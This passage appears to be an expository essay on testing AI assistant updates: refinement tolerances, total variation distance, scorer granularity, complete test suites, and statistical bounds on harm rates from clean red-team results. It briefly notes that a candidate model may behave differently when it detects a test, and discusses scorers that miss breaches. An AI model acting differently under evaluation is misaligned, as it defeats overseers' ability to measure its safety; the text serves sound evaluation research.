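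Their paper includes two processes whose results on one test are {0, ½, 1} and {½}. Two versions of the shop's assistant can produce the same sets. A customer gives an order number and then asks for a refund or a replacement, and the assistant passes if it provides what the customer asked for. Nobody has assigned probabilities to the customer's choice. The early assistant tosses a coin when it gets the order number to decide whether to open the refund form or the replacement form. The late assistant waits for the request and then tosses a coin to decide whether to grant it.

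If a scheduler can see which form is open, it can make the customer always ask for the thing on that form, and the early assistant passes every time, or always ask for the other thing, and it never passes. If the customer asks for a refund whichever form is open, the early assistant passes half the time. The late assistant passes half the time under every scheduler. The early assistant therefore ranks higher under may testing and lower under must testing.

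Real customers can't see the open form, and a customer who decides without seeing it has an even chance with either assistant. Bernardo and colleagues object to the standard definition for a similar reason. A test with unassigned choices can in effect copy the process mid-run and treat the copies differently, which may give questionable success probabilities. Their alternative compares success probabilities separately for each sequence of actions, and it does not distinguish the two assistants on this test. They also object to comparing only the largest and smallest values, since these are the same for {0, 1} and {0, ½, 1}.

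The shop can avoid most of this by fixing its routing rules and scripting the customer's side of every test. Priami calls a guarantee policy-specific if it holds for one fixed set of such rules, and policy-robust if it holds however the choices are made. If some choices remain open, it is prudent to use the smallest pass probability for a safety claim. From here on, all choices are fixed, so p_M(t) is a single number.

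### Refinement up to a tolerance

Requiring the candidate's pass probability to be at least the incumbent's on every test would reject a candidate for slipping from 0.9000 to 0.8999. Castiglioni (2018), in *Trace and Testing Metrics on Nondeterministic Probabilistic Processes*, therefore allows a loss of up to ε. Restricted to a finite suite T, the condition is that the candidate refines the incumbent up to tolerance ε if

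p_candidate(t) ≥ p_incumbent(t) − ε for every test t in T.

The smallest ε that satisfies this is the largest loss on any single test, or zero if no test got worse. For the models in the earlier shop example, each test uses one of the three prompts, and only a breach counts as a failure.

| Model | Late refund | Someone's address | Mixing cleaners | Smallest tolerance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
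| Incumbent | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | (baseline) |
| Copy | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Narrowed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cautious | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| High scorer | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Repaired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The narrowed model refined the incumbent when only the sets of possible replies counted, but once probabilities count too, it needs a tolerance of 0.5, which is too large for any sensible shop to accept. The high scorer needs the same tolerance, even though its average pass probability over the three tests equals the incumbent's. The cautious model, which hands everything over to staff, needs no tolerance because helpfulness doesn't improve a model's results on this suite.

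A fixed ε works poorly for rare harms. If the incumbent fails a test once in a million runs, a tolerance of one percentage point lets the candidate fail about 10,000 times in a million. The shop could set a much smaller tolerance on tests for the most serious harms, or limit the ratio of the two failure rates. Either way, it has to estimate the probabilities from repeated runs, and the smaller the tolerance, the more runs it needs.

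### Tolerances along a chain of updates

Exact refinement carries over from one release to the next without loss. Refinement up to a tolerance does not. Suppose M0, M1, …, Mn are successive releases, and each M_i refines its predecessor on the same suite up to tolerance ε_i. Then for every test t,

p_Mn(t) ≥ p_Mn−1(t) − ε_n ≥ p_Mn−2(t) − ε_n−1 − ε_n ≥ … ≥ p_M0(t) − (ε_1 + … + ε_n).

So the last release refines the first up to the sum of the tolerances. This follows from the triangle inequality, which Castiglioni proves for testing distances in general, including those between systems with unassigned choices.

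If each of ten updates can lower a test's pass rate by one percentage point, the rate can fall by ten points in total. A test that the first release passed 99% of the time could drop to 89%, raising failures from 1 to 11 in every 100 runs, even though every comparison along the way found the new release acceptable. The loss reaches ten points only if every update loses its full point on the same test. If each update loses its point on a different test, no test gets worse by more than one point.

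Because of this drift, refinement with a fixed ε above zero is not a preorder. The shop can stop the drift by comparing each candidate with the first release as well as with its predecessor. If every candidate stays within one point of the first release on every test, the total loss on the suite never exceeds one point, however many updates there are. Limiting the ratio of failure rates doesn't avoid the problem, since ratios multiply: ten updates that each raise the failure rate by a tenth raise it by a factor of about 2.6. (The risk of a wrong verdict at each update also accumulates, and controlling it is a separate statistical problem.)

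Tolerances also add when two changed systems work together. Castiglioni shows that the distance between two combined systems is at most the sum of the distances between their parts. A shop that replaces both its assistant and its refund-approval program should therefore allow for both changes when it sets a tolerance for the combined system.

### Total variation distance

A tolerance on a suite limits the loss on the tests in that suite. Total variation distance can limit it for every test at once. Fix the customer's side of a conversation, and let P(y) and Q(y) be the probabilities that the incumbent and the candidate produce transcript y. The distance is

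TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_y |P(y) − Q(y)|.

Suppose that, for some prompt, the incumbent gives a proper reply with probability 0.90, a hand-over with 0.09 and a breach with 0.01, and the candidate's figures are 0.93, 0.04 and 0.03. The differences are 0.03, 0.05 and 0.02, so the distance is half of 0.10, or 0.05. (Here each kind of reply counts as one transcript.)

This is also the largest gap in pass rates that any pass-fail rule can produce. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the total probability the candidate loses on some transcripts equals the total it gains on others, and each is half the sum. If a rule passes exactly the transcripts that became less likely, its pass rate falls by the total loss. In the example, that rule passes only hand-overs, and its pass rate falls by 5 points. Under the rule the shop cares about, which fails only breaches, the pass rate falls by 2 points.

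If the total variation distance between two models is at most δ however a customer conducts the conversation, then their probabilities of passing any test, including tests not yet written, differ by at most δ. *Observer-Quotient Security* (Alpay and Sarıoğlu, 2026), a cryptography preprint, defines the distance between two states in the same way, as the largest total variation that any observer in a stated class can see.

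Conversely, if the candidate refines the incumbent up to ε under every scoring rule, the two are within ε of each other. Every rule has a counterpart that swaps pass and fail, and refinement under both means that the candidate's pass probability can be at most ε lower or ε higher than the incumbent's. Refinement over all scoring rules is therefore the same as closeness, and for ε = 0 it is equality. But closeness doesn't distinguish improvement from regression. The repaired model, for example, is at distance 0.5 from the incumbent on the question about cleaners, and the whole distance is improvement. To make that distinction, the shop has to use only rules under which failing really is worse.

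Total variation distance is easy to confuse with the largest difference in the probability of any single output. Castiglioni uses "total variation" for what is in effect that largest difference, but the two quantities can differ greatly. If the incumbent picks evenly among 1,000 safe replies and the candidate among 1,000 harmful ones, no single reply's probability differs by more than 0.001, but the total variation distance is 1.

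Small differences per token can add up over a reply. If the two models' next-token distributions are within 0.001 of each other after every history, their distributions over 500-token replies can be as far apart as 1 − 0.999^500, or about 0.39. This happens if one model always writes the same token and the other departs from it with probability 0.001 at each step. As the replies get longer, the distance for that pair approaches 1. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (2017) uses finite traces for a similar reason, since they give a much less conservative measure. The paper also cites a proof that deciding whether the distance over infinite traces exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in every case.

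Sampling settings also affect the distance between two models' output distributions. In the top-2 example, the distance is 0.02 before truncation and 0.34 after it, because truncation removes a different token from each model's distribution and rescales the rest. Greedy decoding can increase a distance of 0.02 to 1 if the models rank two nearly tied top tokens in opposite orders. A bound on the distance is therefore useful only if it applies to the distributions the deployed assistant samples from.

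### The scorer as part of the observer

An observer has two parts, a sender of messages and a scorer of results, so two observers that send the same messages can score the results differently. We can treat a scorer as a function that turns each transcript into a record, such as "refused" or a grade from 0 to 5. Priami says that scorer g refines scorer f if f's record can be computed from g's, so that f(y) = r(g(y)) for some function r and every transcript y. In the workplace benchmark of Li and colleagues, the grades from 0 to 5 refine the pass-fail mark at grade 3, because the grade determines the mark.

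If two models are equivalent under the finer scorer, they are also equivalent under the coarser one, and making the record coarser cannot increase the total variation distance between their records. Models that are equivalent under the coarser scorer can still differ under the finer one. Suppose a customer asks how to make a poisonous gas from cleaning products, and a refusal classifier checks for an apology and a statement that the assistant can't help. The incumbent always refuses and stops there. The candidate always begins with the same refusal, but in 40% of runs it goes on to name the two products. The classifier labels every run of both models "refused", so the distance between their records is 0. With a scorer that has separate labels for a clean refusal, a refusal with harmful detail and a full answer, the distance is 0.4.

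Priami tests the same idea on a small scale, running six sorting programs on all 121 lists of up to four numbers drawn from −1, 0 and 1. An observer that checks only the returned list can't distinguish two programs that sort a copy from one that overwrites the original, but an observer that also checks the original afterwards can. The experiment involves no language model, but it has no sampling error because it covers every input in its range.

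A result from a coarse scorer is valid for the distinctions that scorer makes, but it can't be extended to finer ones. Alpay and Sarıoğlu note that a single extra channel of observation can invalidate a security proof. The shop's log of database calls is one such channel. Two assistants may write identical replies while one looks up other customers' addresses.

Some pairs of scorers are not ordered. For example, a scorer that checks for private data and one that checks for dangerous advice may each detect problems that the other misses. The shop can refine both by keeping both records.

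Real scorers also make mistakes, and missed breaches can hide a regression. Suppose the incumbent breaches in 2% of runs and the candidate in 6%, and the scorer catches half of each model's breaches. The recorded rates are 1% and 3%, a gap of two points, so the candidate stays within a three-point tolerance although the true gap is four points. If the candidate's breaches are harder to spot, the order can reverse. A scorer that catches 90% of the incumbent's breaches and 20% of the candidate's records rates of 1.8% and 1.2%, which makes the candidate look safer.

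## When finitely many tests are enough

If we know nothing about how a model works, we cannot infer its replies to some prompts from its replies to others. Treat the incumbent as a deterministic function f from inputs to outputs, where an input is a complete script of customer messages. Suppose a finite suite leaves some input x untested, and let g be a model that agrees with f on every input except x, where g breaches the specification and f doesn't. Both models get identical results on the suite, so any rule that turns results into a verdict gives them the same verdict, even though f is the incumbent and g differs from it. If f also complies with the specification on every input, then f refines the specification and g doesn't, so the suite cannot establish that a model refines the specification.

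This proves that g exists as a function, but not that anyone would build it or that training would produce it. The argument works because g may be any function. The argument also needs an untested input, so it doesn't apply to the sorting programs that Priami ran on every list in their range.

### Restricting the class of models

Suppose the shop has a program that calculates delivery charges, and the engineers know that it adds a fixed fee to a fixed price per kilogram. If it charges correctly for a 1 kg parcel and a 2 kg parcel, it charges correctly for every parcel, because only one straight line passes through two points. Two tests are enough here because the engineers have already ruled out every function that isn't a straight line.

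A fault domain is the class of systems that testers are prepared to consider. A suite is complete for a fault domain if every correct system passes it and every incorrect system in the domain fails it. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) point out in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that a complete suite stays complete if one adds tests to it or removes systems from the domain. It may stop being complete if one adds systems to the domain.

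The best-studied domains consist of finite-state machines. Such a machine is always in one of a fixed number of states, and its current state and the next input together determine its output and its next state. No finite suite is complete for all finite-state machines, because if the longest test has N inputs, a machine can count its inputs, behave correctly for the first N and go wrong afterwards. Counting to N takes many states, so a limit on the number of states rules that machine out. *Intrinsic Properties of Complete Test Suites* (2015) gives the usual definition, which is that a suite is m-complete if it exposes every machine that has at most m states and is not equivalent to the specification.

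This line of work began with Edward Moore's 1956 paper on experiments with machines whose internal workings are hidden. Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis write in *Black Box Checking* that Moore posed the problems of working out an unknown machine's state diagram and of checking that a machine conforms to a given design. Vaandrager and Melse add that he was describing thought experiments and did not aim for practical methods. Practical suites came with the W-method, which Vasilevskii and Chow found independently (Chow's paper appeared in 1978).

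### The W-method on a two-state assistant

Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, describe the W-method as follows. The tester has a specification machine and assumes that the implementation has at most k more states than the specification. Each test starts from the initial state and joins three pieces:

1. **Reach every state.** The first piece comes from a state cover C, a set of input sequences that together lead to every reachable state of the specification. C includes the empty sequence, which leads to the initial state.
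2. **Try every input.** The second piece is any sequence of at most k + 1 inputs.
3. **Tell the resulting states apart.** The third piece comes from a characterisation set W. For any two states that behave differently, W contains a sequence that reveals the difference.

The suite contains every combination of the three pieces, and the tester compares all the outputs with those of the specification.

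The shop could use the method to test a two-state refund desk, which has the same structure as Vaandrager and Melse's example of a turnstile. A customer can only give a valid order number (g) or request a refund (r). The desk must pay one refund per order number.

| State | After g | After r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting (initial) | notes the number; becomes Ready | asks for a number; stays Waiting |
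| Ready | notes the number; stays Ready | pays the refund; becomes Waiting |

The empty sequence reaches Waiting and g reaches Ready, so C contains these two sequences. A refund request gets different answers in the two states, so W needs only r. If the implementation has no extra states, the middle piece is empty, g or r. Two choices for the first piece and three for the second give six combinations, but one sequence occurs twice, and two others are the beginnings of longer ones. That leaves three conversations:

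| Conversation | Correct replies |
| --- | --- |
| r, r | asks, asks |
| g, g, r | notes, notes, pays |
| g, r, r | notes, pays, asks |

Suppose an implementation with at most two states gives all these replies. It answers r by asking for a number at the start and by paying after g, so these are its two states, and its reply to r identifies which one it is in. The first conversation shows that a refund request at the start leaves it in the starting state. The second shows that another order number leaves it in the paying state, and the third shows that paying returns it to the starting state. The engineers have now checked the output and the next state for both inputs in both states, so the implementation behaves correctly in every conversation made up of these two inputs, however long.

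Now suppose the implementation may have a third state. One faulty version refuses a customer's first two requests for a refund without an order number, but pays if the customer asks a third time in a row. It needs only one extra state, for "has just refused once", because the second refusal can move it straight to Ready. This version passes all three conversations, since none of them contains three requests in a row.

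With k = 1, the W-method produces six conversations: rrr, rgr, gggr, ggrr, grgr and grrr. The first exposes the persistent customer's refund. Together, the six expose every faulty version with up to three states.

### Extra states and the combination lock

For the refund desk, the number of conversations is 3 × 2^k, so each extra state doubles it. Ten extra states require 3,072 conversations, and twenty require about 3.1 million. If a desk accepts d different inputs, each extra state multiplies the number of conversations by roughly d.

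In general, if the specification has n states, the W-method needs at most n sequences in C and n in W, so the number of tests is at most

n² × (1 + d + d² + … + d^(k+1)).

Vaandrager and Melse mention a model of the FreeBSD operating system's TCP server, which manages network connections. The model has 55 states and 13 inputs, so the bound is 42,350 tests with no extra states, about 7.2 million with two and about 16 billion with five. Yannakakis's lecture slides, *Testing, Optimization, and Games*, give the total length of the tests as on the order of dn³ for machines with a reliable reset, multiplied by d^k for k extra states. For a fixed k, the effort grows only polynomially with the size of the specification.

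However, k is rarely small. One extra yes-or-no variable in a program can double its number of states, and Vaandrager and Melse say that testers typically have no sensible way to bound the number of states in a system whose internal workings they can't see.

No testing method can avoid the exponential growth, as Moore's combination-lock machine shows. The lock has n states in a row. From each state except the last, one input moves it forward and every other input sends it back to the start. Only the last state is faulty, so the fault appears only after the right n − 1 inputs in succession.

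Suppose a tester applies fewer than d^(n−1) inputs to a machine that has no fault. A run of L inputs contains at most L different stretches of n − 1 consecutive inputs, so at least one of the d^(n−1) possible combinations is missing from the run. The lock that opens to that combination would have given the same responses, so the tester can't distinguish it from the faultless machine, even by choosing each input based on earlier responses. This is the agreement argument again, except that both machines now belong to a class with a fixed number of states.

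With ten inputs and seven states, the lock has a million combinations, but anyone who knows the right one can demonstrate the fault with six inputs. Peled and colleagues show that, for n states and d inputs, guessing the right sequence and checking it takes a number of steps proportional to n + d, whereas a systematic search takes at least about d^(n−1) steps.

*Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines* (2021) constructs test suites that guarantee stated requirements without establishing full equivalence, which is closer to what the shop wants. But Peled and colleagues prove that checking even a single property has the same exponential lower bound as checking equivalence. Their proof uses a "combination lock" machine, which reveals the violation only after a specific sequence of inputs.

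A better-chosen fault domain does help. Vaandrager and Melse limit the depth of the implementation's states instead of their number. Every state must be reachable by a sequence from the state cover followed by at most k inputs. The idea is that states introduced by mistake usually lie close to ordinary use. For the TCP server with k = 2, this domain includes machines with up to 9,309 states, and they prove that the W-method's existing tests are complete for the domain. In the refund example, the same six conversations expose every faulty version with up to five states if each state is at most one message away from the start or from the state after g.

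Some other methods lose this benefit. The SPYH method produces only five conversations for the turnstile, which in the refund desk's terms are: gggr, ggrr, grrr, rgrgr and rrr. They are complete for three states, but Vaandrager and Melse give a faulty five-state machine that passes them all. The conversation grgr, which gives two order numbers with a refund after each, exposes the fault. The suite includes that sequence only in rgrgr, after an initial refused request, and in the faulty machine that request leads to states that behave correctly.

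### Complete suites for refinement

The W-method tests for equivalence, but *Finite Complete Suites for CSP Refinement Testing* (Peleska, Huang and Cavalcanti, 2019) gives finite suites that test for refinement. These suites cover traces refinement, which compares only traces, and failures refinement, which also compares refusals.

The theorem assumes that the reference process has a finite number of states, p, and neither terminates nor diverges. It also assumes that the implementation doesn't diverge and has at most q states, where q is at least p. Both p and q count states in a standard form of the process, in which each trace leads to exactly one state. Finally, the theorem relies on a "complete testing assumption", which says that finitely many repetitions of a test will show everything the implementation can do in it.

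For traces refinement, a single adaptive test is enough. It lets the implementation choose any permitted event, tracks the corresponding state of the reference process, and reports failure as soon as the implementation does something forbidden. It stops after pq events. Failures refinement takes pq tests, one for each trace length from 0 to pq − 1. Each test follows a permitted trace of its length, then offers a small set of events, at least one of which a correct implementation must accept. The implementation fails if it refuses them all.

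The number pq comes from tracking both processes at once, since together they can be in at most pq pairs of states. A shortest route to any reachable pair never visits the same pair twice, so it has at most pq − 1 steps, and the violation takes one more step.

Peleska and colleagues show that shorter tests would not be enough, using an example that fits the shop. Suppose an assistant may give out at most two goodwill vouchers in a conversation. The reference process needs three states, for zero, one and two vouchers given. The faulty implementation ignores this limit but can give a voucher only on every fourth reply, so it needs four states to count replies. Its third voucher can't come before the twelfth reply, so a suite that stops every conversation after eleven replies would pass it, however many times the engineers ran the suite.

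These suites also grow exponentially. For failures refinement with p = 3 and q = 4, Peleska and colleagues' formula gives a worst case of 8,190 test runs with two kinds of event and about 33.6 million with four. They expect the suites to be used directly only on rather small control systems. For larger ones, they suggest grouping inputs that the system treats alike, and they cite experiments on train speed monitors, airbag controllers and railway route controllers. If q is unknown, they suggest starting at q = p and increasing it for as long as each increase reveals new errors. This is a sensible way to find errors, but it doesn't prove that the last value of q was large enough.

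Without a bound such as q, establishing refinement usually requires infinitely many tests. Cavalcanti and Gaudel (2014), in *Test Selection for Traces Refinement*, note that the theory typically yields infinite test sets, from which practitioners select finite subsets. In this tradition, the proof includes testability hypotheses, which are assumptions that connect the real system to its formal model. A complete suite therefore establishes that if the system satisfies these hypotheses and passes the tests, it conforms to the specification.

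A hypothesis can also include the assumption that part of a system is correct. In *Fault-based refinement-testing for CSP*, Cavalcanti and Simao (2019) choose tests for traces refinement by describing the faulty implementations of interest. Peleska and colleagues explain that such a description can, for example, treat the start-up phase as correct and allow any behaviour afterwards. A shop that keeps its old login program could likewise treat that program as correct and test only the new assistant.

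### What could bound a language model

Peled and colleagues list the assumptions behind their algorithms for testing hidden machines. Four of them have counterparts for a chat assistant:

| Assumption about the machine | Counterpart for a chat assistant |
| --- | --- |
| The tester can reset it | A new conversation resets it, unless it keeps a memory of earlier ones |
| The tester knows its possible inputs | The vocabulary of tokens is known |
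| It is deterministic | This holds only if the same conversation always gets the same reply |
| The tester knows a bound on its states | Any obvious bound is astronomically large |

The third assumption fails for assistants that sample their replies. The complete testing assumption cannot replace it, because a very improbable reply will not appear in any feasible number of repetitions. The rest of this section therefore considers a deterministic assistant, which is the easiest case.

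Such an assistant does have finitely many states if it remembers only the current conversation and the conversation has a maximum length. Its state is then the text so far. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of 100-token prompts is

100,000^100 = (10^5)^100 = 10^500.

A suite of a trillion prompts would cover one part in 10^488 of the possible prompts. Even if only ten tokens made sense at each of the 100 positions, there would still be 10^100 sensible prompts. The bound from counting states is therefore too large for any tester to use.

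Peled and colleagues suggest counting only the distinctions that matter for the property under test, since a large system may behave like a small machine with respect to that property. A telephone switch can have millions of lines of code and still handle call waiting with a few states. An assistant's handling of refunds may be equally simple, but this is harder to check than in ordinary software, where testers can often analyse the code or measure which states their tests reach. The assistant's rules are spread across its learned parameters, so no line of code corresponds to "pay after the third request". Proving properties of the parameters is a different approach from testing.

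**Smoothness.** One could instead assume that the models treat similar prompts similarly, for example that a pass on one prompt guarantees a pass on every prompt that differs from it in at most r tokens. With r = 1, each test would cover about 10^7 prompts, and a complete suite would still need at least 10^493 tests. Even with r = 50, which would let half the tokens change, it would need more than 10^220 tests.

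The assumption is also false for any good assistant. "Which cleaners can I mix?" and "Which cleaners can I never mix?" differ by one word and need very different answers. Measuring distance by meaning would handle this example, but the shop would need a reliable measure of meaning and a proven limit on how quickly the assistant's behaviour changes with it. Even then, if meaning had only twenty independent dimensions and the shop divided each into ten intervals, there would be 10^20 cells to test.

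Finitely many tests are enough if the candidate must come from a known class of N models. For each model in the class that isn't equivalent to the incumbent, the tester chooses one input on which the two differ. These inputs form a complete suite of at most N − 1 tests. For neural networks, N is huge. A billion 16-bit parameters have 2^16,000,000,000 possible settings, although many of them behave alike.

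Restricting the class to models with short descriptions doesn't help much, because the g of the agreement argument has a description barely longer than the incumbent's. "Breach on prompt x, and otherwise reply as the incumbent does" adds only a few words of program and the prompt itself. A 100-token prompt takes about 1,661 bits, or 208 bytes. If the length limit exceeds the incumbent's description by a few hundred bytes, the class contains a version of g for each of the 10^500 prompts of that length, and each test catches only the version that breaches on the prompt tested. A useful assumption would have to specify which exceptions training can produce, not just how long their descriptions are.

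**Monotonicity.** Some requests have a natural order. Suppose the shop's assistant should grant refunds up to 30 days after purchase and up to £100, and refuse all others. Suppose also that whenever it refuses a request, it refuses every request that is at least as late and for at least as much money. Three tests are then enough:

- It refuses a refund of £0.01 on day 31, so it refuses everything after day 30.
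- It refuses a refund of £100.01 on day 0, so it refuses everything above £100.
- It grants a refund of £100 on day 30, so it grants everything up to both limits. (If it refused an earlier or smaller request, it would have to refuse this one too.)

With 366 possible days and amounts up to £1,000, these three tests settle 36.6 million cases. They do so only for one fixed wording of the request, and they rely on monotonicity, which is itself a claim about all 36.6 million cases. An assistant that learned from examples might refuse £101 and grant £500. For free text, it isn't clear what the order would be, because a longer or more insistent request is not always harder to refuse correctly.

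Of the three assumptions, monotonicity saves the most tests, and the shop can make it true by design. It can have a small conventional program, instead of the language model, decide on refunds by comparing the date and the amount with fixed limits. It can do the same for order numbers with the two-state refund desk. Engineers can read such a program, count its states and run a complete suite on it. If payments can be made only through the program, the guarantee holds whatever the assistant writes to the customer.

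This doesn't work for advice about cleaning products, where the text of the reply is what can cause harm. The shop can instead draw prompts at random and estimate how often the assistant fails. This requires no restriction on the class of models, but it can't rule out rare failures.

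## What a clean result says about a model's harm rate

Random sampling can support the claim that the shop's assistant rarely gives dangerous advice, but it can't show that the assistant never does. To make "rarely" exact, the shop needs a harm rate, which is the probability that a model fails a randomly drawn test. A harm rate depends on the scoring rule and on an input distribution, which sets the chance of drawing each prompt.

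Suppose the engineers replace the 500 prompts they wrote with 500 drawn at random from the messages customers send. They run each prompt once, and the assistant passes every time. The assistant may still breach on a message they didn't draw, but that breach matters only in proportion to how often customers send the message. If breaches were common, the random sample would probably have included one.

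### The rule of three

If a model has harm rate p and the n trials are independent, the chance that it passes all of them is (1 − p)^n. With 500 trials, this probability is 0.7% for a harm rate of 1% and 61% for a harm rate of 0.1%. A clean result on 500 trials is therefore strong evidence against a harm rate of 1% but hardly any evidence against 0.1%.

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have a probability of exactly 5%:

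(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives 0.6% for the shop's 500 prompts. For the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, the exact bound is 0.57%, or one in 174.

The 95% describes the procedure. If the shop certifies "harm rate below 0.6%" only after 500 passes out of 500, a model with a higher rate has at most a 5% chance of being certified. The probability that this model's rate is below 0.6% need not be 95%, because it also depends on what the shop had reason to believe before testing. Breaches can also still occur within the bound. If customers send 10,000 messages a week, a rate of 0.6% means about 60 breaches a week. Hanley and Lippman-Hand made this point about medicine in 1983, stressing that seeing no events does not justify concluding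 that there is no risk, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts.

The calculation doesn't assume every prompt is equally risky. A harm rate of 0.5% might mean that the assistant always breaches on one message in 200, or that each message has a 1 in 200 chance of producing a breach. To investigate a particular prompt, the engineers have to run it many times. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply the same kind of bound to repeated replies to one fixed prompt. Their version is two-sided. It splits the 5% between an upper and a lower limit, which raises the upper limit after a clean result to about 3.7/n.

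Repeated runs can reveal many harmful replies that a single run misses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. With greedy decoding, Olmo-3-7B gave a harmful reply to only one request, but when they sampled 10,000 replies per request, 56 requests produced at least one harmful reply. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests that produced a harmful reply rose from 1.6% to 74%.

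### How far a clean result moves the odds

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a likelihood ratio to measure how much a clean result should change the shop's mind, which a confidence bound doesn't measure. The paper is a single-author preprint from a company's research lab, but its mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, and its main figures are easy to check.

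Kaur compares two hypotheses. On the worse one, the model's harm rate is p. On the better one, it is rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability on the worse hypothesis divided by its probability on the better one:

Λ₀ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n.

The new odds of the worse hypothesis are its previous odds multiplied by Λ₀. If the worse hypothesis is a harm rate of 1% and the better one is 0.5%, each clean prompt multiplies these odds by 0.99/0.995. The odds in favour of the better hypothesis double after 138 clean prompts and increase tenfold after 458. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 clean prompts give a ratio of only 0.77, so someone who started with even odds would still give the worse hypothesis a probability of 44%.

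The likelihood ratio measures only how well one harm rate fits the result relative to another. After 520 clean prompts, a rate of 0.5% is about 14 times as well supported as 1%. But a model with a rate of 0.5% would pass all 520 only about 7% of the time, so a still lower rate would fit the result better than either.

Now suppose the shop wants a clean result to improve the odds by a factor of F. This takes about ln F / ((1 − r)p) prompts. If nobody can afford more than N trials, the same formula gives a boundary for the harm rate:

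p_min ≈ ln F / ((1 − r)N).

Kaur's two theorems show that the shop can run enough trials for a clean result to improve the odds by a factor of F if p is above this boundary, but not if p is below it. With a limit of 100,000 trials, a required factor of 2 and a halved rate, the boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000. If the shop requires a factor of 10 instead, the boundary rises to 4.6 in 100,000.

Kaur derives F from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the odds start out even, then F should be 100. The table gives the number of prompts a model must pass, with no failures, to meet different standards when r is one half.

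| Standard | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Odds improve by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with rate p has less than a 5% chance of a clean result | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds improve by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds improve by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

### When the model fails once

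Suppose the assistant instead fails exactly one of 520 prompts. When r is one half, a failure is twice as probable on the worse hypothesis, so it doubles the odds of that hypothesis. The 519 passes lower them again:

Λ₁ = (1/r) × [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^(n−1).

| Rates compared | Expected failures in 520 | No failures | One failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% and 0.5% | 5.2 and 2.6 | 13.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 6.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
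| 0.2% and 0.1% | 1.04 and 0.52 | 1.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.2 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.52 and 0.26 | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.052 and 0.026 | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.9 to 1 for the higher rate |

When comparing harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, a single failure favours the lower rate, since we would expect more than one failure at either rate. For very rare harms, where one candidate rate is still twice the other, we would expect a clean result at either rate, so getting one is almost no evidence, while a failure nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate.

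Kaur calculates that the two results carry equal evidence when p is about 0.13%, and that the clean result carries more above that rate. Her statement that a clean result can outweigh a failure is easy to misread. When p is between about 0.13% and 0.27%, a failure counts against the model and a clean result counts more strongly in its favour. Above about 0.27%, both results favour the better hypothesis and differ only in strength.

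All of this concerns how often the model fails. Whether it can fail at all is a separate question, which a single confirmed failure settles. Kaur warns that mixing the two questions can make a failure look about eighteen times as strong, as evidence, as a clean result.

### Why attack success rate is not enough

Red teams are people or programs that try to provoke failures, often adapting their attacks as they go. They commonly report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain a harmful reply. Kaur shows that this rate alone doesn't determine how much we can learn about the model from a failed attack.

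Let q₁ be the probability that a procedure provokes harm from an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it does so from an acceptable one. If the procedure provokes no harm, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable is (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀). For example, if a campaign of attacks works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure against a candidate multiplies the odds that the candidate is acceptable by 0.9/0.1, or nine. With a fixed list of prompts, the same effect takes about 4,400 passes if an unsafe model produces harm on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%.

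If the campaign works on 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, even five failed campaigns improve the odds only 7.6 times. If it works on 90% of both, its failure is no evidence at all. The success rate against unsafe models is 90% in all these cases. (Kaur chose the numbers as illustrations. One of her captions puts two orders of magnitude between the evidence from one campaign of the 90/10 kind and five of the 90/85 kind, but her own figures, 3.17 and 2.92 bits, are nearly equal.)

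To use this result, a red team has to count whole campaigns as trials. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the last reply, has completed one trial. The team also needs to measure q₁ on a positive control, a model known to have the harmful behaviour. Measuring q₀ is harder, since it requires models already known to be acceptable. If the candidate behaves differently when it detects a test, the q₁ measured on the control will be too high.

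### The audit of eight suites

Kaur compared eight evaluation suites with these thresholds. She took only the number of prompts from each suite and assumed the harm rates. Seven of the eight have at least the 299 prompts needed to give a model with a 1% harm rate less than a 5% chance of a clean result. The exception, XSTest, has 250.

None has the 2,995 prompts needed for a rate of 0.1%, since the largest, a subset of SafetyBench, has 2,100. A model with that rate would pass all 520 AdvBench prompts 59% of the time and all 313 prompts of another suite, StrongREJECT, 73% of the time. For a rate of 0.001%, the requirement is more than 140 times the size of the largest suite. (Detecting that one model has half the harm rate of another is a separate and harder problem.)

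The preprint overstates its finding that current suites meet every standard in the table at a harm rate of 1%. A factor of 100 requires 915 prompts, and AdvBench has fewer, so it supports only a factor of 10. The suites also measure different things. XSTest checks whether models refuse harmless requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The audit therefore compares sample sizes under assumed harm rates and does not rank the suites.

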